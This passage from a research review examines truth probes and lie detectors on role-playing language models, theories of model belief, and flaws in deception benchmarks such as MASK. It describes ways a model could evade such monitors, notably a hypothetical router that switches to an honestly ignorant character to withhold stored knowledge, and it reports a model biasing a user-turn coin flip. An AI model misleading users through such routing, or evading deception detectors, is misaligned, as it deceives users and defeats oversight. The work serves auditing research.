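| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | Prompt, biographical questions or training | Several turns of conversation | One-line system prompt |
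| Tested text | Claims in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | Short answers in the assistant's turn |
| Probe's training data | Plain true and false statements | Ordinary and opposite-day answers | Varied between probes |
| Measure | Shift in the scores of false claims | Margin between right and wrong answers | AUROC of true against false answers |

The probe results probably don't depend mainly on whose turn contains the statement or on who wrote the text. The turn could matter because a network playing Darwin may process a user's claim about the aether without attributing it to Darwin. Von Klinski and colleagues raise a related concern, that the model might never have made such statements itself. But when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's own turn, their results did not change significantly. Replayed conversations also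 had much the same effect on Gemma as a conversation it had really taken part in.

The length of the conversation isn't enough to explain the reversal either. The 32 biographical questions also form a long context in which the model has supposedly answered as the character many times, yet they changed the truth scores relatively little. Those answers were about the character's life, whereas the model's earlier lines in the chakra conversation supported the same ideas that the test questions later asked about. Perhaps the reversal happens only when the speaker has already taken a position on the topic. Comparing two conversations of equal length, only one of which includes earlier claims about the topic, would test this.

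The distinction between general and topical facts fits that explanation. Playing a believer in chakras doesn't require a network to change its answer about sound in a vacuum. An auditor who tests a probe on general facts could therefore find it accurate and then trust it on the topic where it has reversed. But topical questions don't always cause a reversal. Von Klinski and colleagues asked only about subjects on which the character contradicts the facts, and their probe still ranked most answers correctly.

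Probe outputs may depend more on the character when claims are contested. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compares truth and morality probes in eight models playing liberal or conservative characters. When the probes' probabilities differed significantly between the two characters, the difference was in the expected direction in all but one case. It is also harder to say what a probe should output for political statements if it follows the network rather than the character.

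The remaining difference is in how the probes were trained. Training on opposite-day examples makes a probe robust to an explicit instruction to reverse answers, but perhaps not to a role that develops over several turns. The new probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* was trained on similar examples and on statements in chat format, and it reads a different token. Applying both probes to the chakra conversation and the 15 characters would show how much of the disagreement comes from the probes.

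Refitting a probe for each condition can also make it worse. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted earlier under another wording scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfect on conversations with allies, so testing them on honest answers couldn't have revealed which one would fail. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted their probes on plain statements rather than a character's answers, so they may not have this exact problem. But their gaps of 0.201 and 0.04 for the same trained characters are a reason to report results with both the old and the new probe.

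The studies also measure different things, so a shift in the first is compatible with a good AUROC in the third. If a false claim's score rises from 0.38 to 0.43 while the corresponding true claim's score stays at 0.86, the character has affected the probe, but the probe still ranks the two claims correctly. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, however, wrong answers came to score above right ones.

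Probes aren't necessarily more reliable on larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, the reversals were clear in the models with 12 and 27 billion weights but hardly appeared in the one with 4 billion. Yet when Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models, using prompts that told or encouraged the models to lie, the detectors generally did better on more capable models. More capable models may distinguish truth from lies more clearly when they have an explicit reason to lie, and also adapt more fully to a role that builds up over a conversation.

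An auditor using a truth probe on a character should therefore test it in the same context as the disputed statement. The auditor can insert several known true and false answers at that point in the conversation, including some on the same topic. If the probe separates the true answers from the false ones, its score for the disputed answer is somewhat informative. If it ranks them at random or in reverse, reusing the cut-off from a fresh conversation could give a confident wrong result.

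### Detecting the kind of speaker

Some researchers look for directions that track the character instead. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two small Llama models answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the few directions along which these averages differed most. The main direction separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default assistant was close to the honest group.

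They then described each new response by its position along three of these directions and trained a probe on those three numbers instead of thousands of activations. With so few inputs, the probe is less likely to learn accidental features of its training data. For most pairs of datasets, this improved performance when they trained the probe on one and tested it on the other, but the probe sometimes did worse on new examples from its training dataset.

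Such a probe might warn an auditor that the network is playing a deceptive speaker, but it isn't designed to show which facts the network has stored. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a further weakness, crediting the point to Marks and colleagues. A network could mislead a user by switching to a character who is honestly ignorant. If the assistant became someone who had never heard of a dangerous chemical, its denial would be sincere and it would look honest, even though the network had stored the recipe for it.

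## Whether the network has beliefs apart from its characters

An assistant may become a character who has never heard of a dangerous chemical, even though the network has stored the recipe for it. The character believes its own denial, so the denial could be a lie only if the network has beliefs of its own. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a network can believe anything. Their positions lead to different predictions, some of which experiments have begun to test.

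### No voice behind the roles

Shanahan and colleagues hold that the network has no beliefs. They distinguish the *simulator*, which is the base model together with the program that samples from it, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, as a role in a play can, but the simulator has neither. On this view, a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has met another character and hasn't uncovered the network's real personality.

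They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes/no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. It had therefore never settled on one, although it could have done so by writing the object down in hidden reasoning.

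This should happen only when nothing in the weights or the context fixes the answer. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word, and it kept choosing that word when they asked it to pick any word. Shanahan and colleagues can accept this. When a chatbot wrongly names France as world champion, their explanation is that its weights encode incorrect information. They deny that the network has beliefs but accept that it encodes information, so their thesis is no objection to an auditor who asks only about encoded knowledge.

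### An assistant selected from many characters

Marks and colleagues argue that the distinction between simulator and character mostly survives post-training, a question Shanahan and colleagues left open. According to their *persona selection model*, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply.

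This explains some odd results. After training on archaic names for birds, an assistant stated that the United States has 38 states, which was correct in 1882. The training probably made the assistant speak as someone from the nineteenth century, and is unlikely to have erased knowledge of the other twelve states from the weights. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without showing it any German answers. When they told the model to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German, using a stored fact about the character to write the character's lines.

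A third result, which fits less neatly, comes from a test in which a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, some with the sides swapped, it generally favoured the side that led to the task the assistant prefers, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

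A neutral simulator of users has no reason to bias the coin flip. Either post-training changed how the network writes other speakers, or something other than the assistant has preferences, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, an auditor who changes the speaker can't assume that the new one is independent of the assistant. When Qwen3 models wrote the user's lines about Chinese politics, those lines revealed less than the assistant's did, which supports the same conclusion.

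Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. In between, post-training might produce a simple *router*, a mechanism that selects which character speaks. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever character holds their attention, even if no character has that goal.

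The chemical example would be a case of routing. If training rewarded the model for withholding the recipe, a router could learn to respond to the subject by selecting a character who doesn't know the recipe. The replies would then reliably mislead users, even though no character lied and the router had nothing as elaborate as a belief.

### Beliefs that belong to a conversation

Keeling and Street (2026) agree in *What's it like to be a chat?* that characters have beliefs but deny that these beliefs are inside the network. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that the persisting companion in a chat is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the transcript to connect them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, where giving the new doctor a full transcript doesn't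 make her the same person as the old one.

Keeling and Street answer that two copies of a model are exact duplicates, unlike two doctors, so the second copy continues the conversation as the first would have. They concede that this doesn't cover services that pass some questions to a different model. More generally, they answer that the user and the network create the character together, as two players of *Dungeons & Dragons* create a queen and a bard, each working out what the other's character thinks. The character is a real pattern in the conversation because people can't in practice predict the exchange without attributing beliefs to the character. Keeling and Street leave open whether it is conscious.

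Suppose that a service switches networks halfway through a chat with a simulated Darwin, and that only the first network has stored anything about DNA. The second network would continue the character from the transcript, and Darwin would still deny having heard of DNA. If his ignorance belongs to the conversation, it can persist after the switch to a network that lacks this knowledge, so we can't use it to infer what either network knows about DNA. The likelihood ratio of 1 for the denial from 1882 supports the same conclusion without any theory of characters.

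### Truth as what reliable authors write

Research on latent knowledge, such as the search for a truth direction, starts from a different assumption, that the network stores facts and each character draws on some of them. The network must also store falsehoods, because it needs both Aristotle's astronomy and modern astronomy to write characters who believe one or the other. If the network itself believes only the modern version, something has to mark that version as true, even though nobody labelled the statements in the training text as true or false.

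*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests where such a mark could come from. It builds on Jacob Andreas's 2022 argument that a network can infer what a text's author is like and use this to predict the next word. Reliable authors share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A network could group these authors and recognise the kind of statement they make. "True" inside the network would then mean roughly "what a reliable author would write".

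The first test used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that invites popular misconceptions. A linear probe on the activations for the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy. This suggests that the network had partly determined whether its answer would be truthful before writing any of it, though the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have been detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

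The researchers then trained the model on true or false answers and tested it on unrelated questions. The table shows the percentage of answers they judged truthful. The second test has 83 questions about misconceptions, taken from another collection.

| Training | Other TruthfulQA questions | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
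| Ordinary trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model about the climate, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training switched the model to a truthful persona. Their results are stronger evidence that a model can learn to be generally wrong than that it can learn to be generally right. On the second test, training on true answers raised the score by about four questions, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it by too much to be chance. The large gain on TruthfulQA could partly come from learning patterns in the test, since "no" is often the right answer there.

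The third test used tiny networks trained only on arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for its author, and each operator had a right and a wrong meaning, so "3 op 2" might be 5 for one author and 1 for another. In one version of the training data, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. In the other, each author was right about some operators and wrong about the rest.

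The researchers then asked for equations by an author the network had seen use only three of the four operators. In the first version, if the author had been right about those three, the network gave mostly right answers for the fourth. In the second version, it tended to give wrong answers, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator. The network had seen right answers for every operator in both versions, but it could link them to one another only in the first.

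Probes on the first version's activations just before the answer recovered the right result with 92% to 100% accuracy and the wrong result with 79% to 96% accuracy, depending on the author. Accuracy was much lower for results of an unrelated operation, at 45% to 48% and about 25%. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that matched the author. This supports the idea of a shared store, at least in networks with four layers, explicit author labels and two answers that are equally easy to compute.

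These experiments are evidence that reliable authors share a feature, but they don't show what it is. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. A better test would use a claim that the experts of the time got wrong. If the hypothesis is right, a truth probe on a capable network trained only on text from before 1930 should rate continental drift as false, because most geologists then rejected it. A truth direction in a current network may likewise follow today's experts where they are mistaken.

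### What the default belief settles by definition

*The MASK Benchmark* treats the assistant's default belief as the model's belief. Researchers can measure this belief without deciding what the network is, but the definition assumes that the network believes what the assistant believes.

Under this definition, when the assistant of a censored model such as Qwen3-32B consistently gives the official version of an event, that version is the model's default belief. A speaker described as unbiased states far more of the facts but contradicts this "belief", so a benchmark that applied the definition strictly would count some of the speaker's true statements as lies. An auditor who uses the definition is measuring what one character says by default.

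### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set conditions on representations inside the network instead of choosing a character whose statements count as the network's beliefs. To count as a belief, a representation should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the network should use it. The assistant that denies having information about its user's gender is a good test case because researchers know what information training put in the network.

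To be accurate, the representation must be right about matters the network has had a chance to learn. The models trained on a female user and those trained on a male user all gave answers that suited their user, so the information is accurate, wherever it is.

Coherence requires the representation to mark related statements consistently. If it marks "the user is a woman" as likely, it should mark "the user is a man" and "the user is not a woman" as unlikely. The answers on different subjects are consistent with each other and with the feminine ending in "je suis allée", but this is only indirect evidence about a representation that nobody has yet isolated.

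Uniformity is harder to satisfy. It requires the representation that separates true from false statements about cities to do the same for statements about this user. Truth probes can work on general facts but swap true and false on the topic of a conversation, so a probe that works for cities may not work for the user.

There is good evidence that the network uses the fact of the hidden gender, because the gender plainly affects the assistant's other answers. It may play no part in the denial, since a model can refuse a direct question without first retrieving the answer. The evidence also doesn't show that the network uses a particular representation of the gender. To show that, a researcher would have to find the representation, reverse it, and check whether the feminine "allée" becomes the masculine "allé".

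The fact is therefore encoded and used, but no known representation of it has passed all four tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a different standard, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, by which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. By that standard, an assistant that keeps writing "allée" largely believes that its user is a woman, whatever its activations look like.

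### Lying, or playing a liar

Dennett's standard has its own difficulty, because beliefs predict actions only in combination with desires. If a dog walks past unattended food, we can infer that it probably hasn't noticed the food, because we know dogs want food. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything. A chatbot also seldom does anything except produce text, so an observer can rarely see it act in a way that contradicts what it says.

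Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this undermines most tests of deception detectors. These tests need examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The most worrying kind of deception, like a bluff in poker, depends on what the other player will think. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned a reflex, and a model prompted with a dramatic situation may be writing fiction.

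In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described the agent's rigid posture and unblinking stare. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, although a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying.

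Smith and colleagues showed MASK prompts to four Google models and asked whether each was a system prompt the model would be likely to encounter in real use. For comparison, they included prompts that developers had written for real applications. Every model except Gemma 3 27B judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Because the question itself might arouse suspicion, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write each prompt. It very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

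The assistant gave these answers after the researchers raised the question, so they don't establish what the network represented while it wrote the agent's reply. The stage directions are better evidence of that. The tests do show that a label such as "lie" depends on an assumption about how the model interpreted the scene.

A prompt may also change what a model believes instead of giving it a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and later wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" This message almost always restored the Gemini identity after MASK prompts, and it also worked after a prompt that said "Pretend you are Qwen". It usually failed after a plain statement that the model was Qwen, although long questioning with convincing evidence could still restore the Gemini identity.

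The researchers conclude that the plain statement had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, though it was a lie relative to the model's default belief. Both descriptions fit everything the model wrote, and both fit the fact that the model, with the same weights, names Google without the prompt.

MASK can mislabel even a clear case of lying. In another of its prompts, the assistant works for a church that has rats or mice, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any. One model admitted that they did, then invented the reassuring detail that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK counts this response as honest because the admission was the only statement under test.

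Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test lie detectors without labels. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards bluffing, and one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector works. The detector would still have to beat a simple rule about which roles in the game usually lie.

### Which conclusions need a theory of belief

The likelihood ratio has no term for belief, so an auditor can calculate it whichever of these positions is right. If a character gives a botanist's exact birthday and the context doesn't contain it, the weights almost certainly do, whether the speaker is a mask, a pattern in a conversation or the model's true self. What an auditor can infer from a fact that reappears when the speaker changes, or from a denial that the role would have required anyway, doesn't depend on the choice of position either.

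Other conclusions need a further assumption:

| Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| "The model lied." | That the assistant's default belief is the model's belief, or that some representation of the truth meets the conditions for belief and was active at the time |
| "The assistant was sincere, so nothing in the system was working to mislead the user." | That no router or other mechanism selects ignorant speakers |
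| "This probe reads truth." | That the truth direction is more than a sign of what reliable authors write |
| "The network accepts this fact and rejects the rival version." | That the network marks one version as true, beyond storing both |
| "The character changed its mind." | That characters have beliefs that last from one reply to the next |

The fourth row matters most for censored models. A character who correctly describes Charter 08 shows that the network has stored the description. But the network has also stored the official account of Liu Xiaobo's detention, so a developer has to test the next character to find out which of the two it will give.
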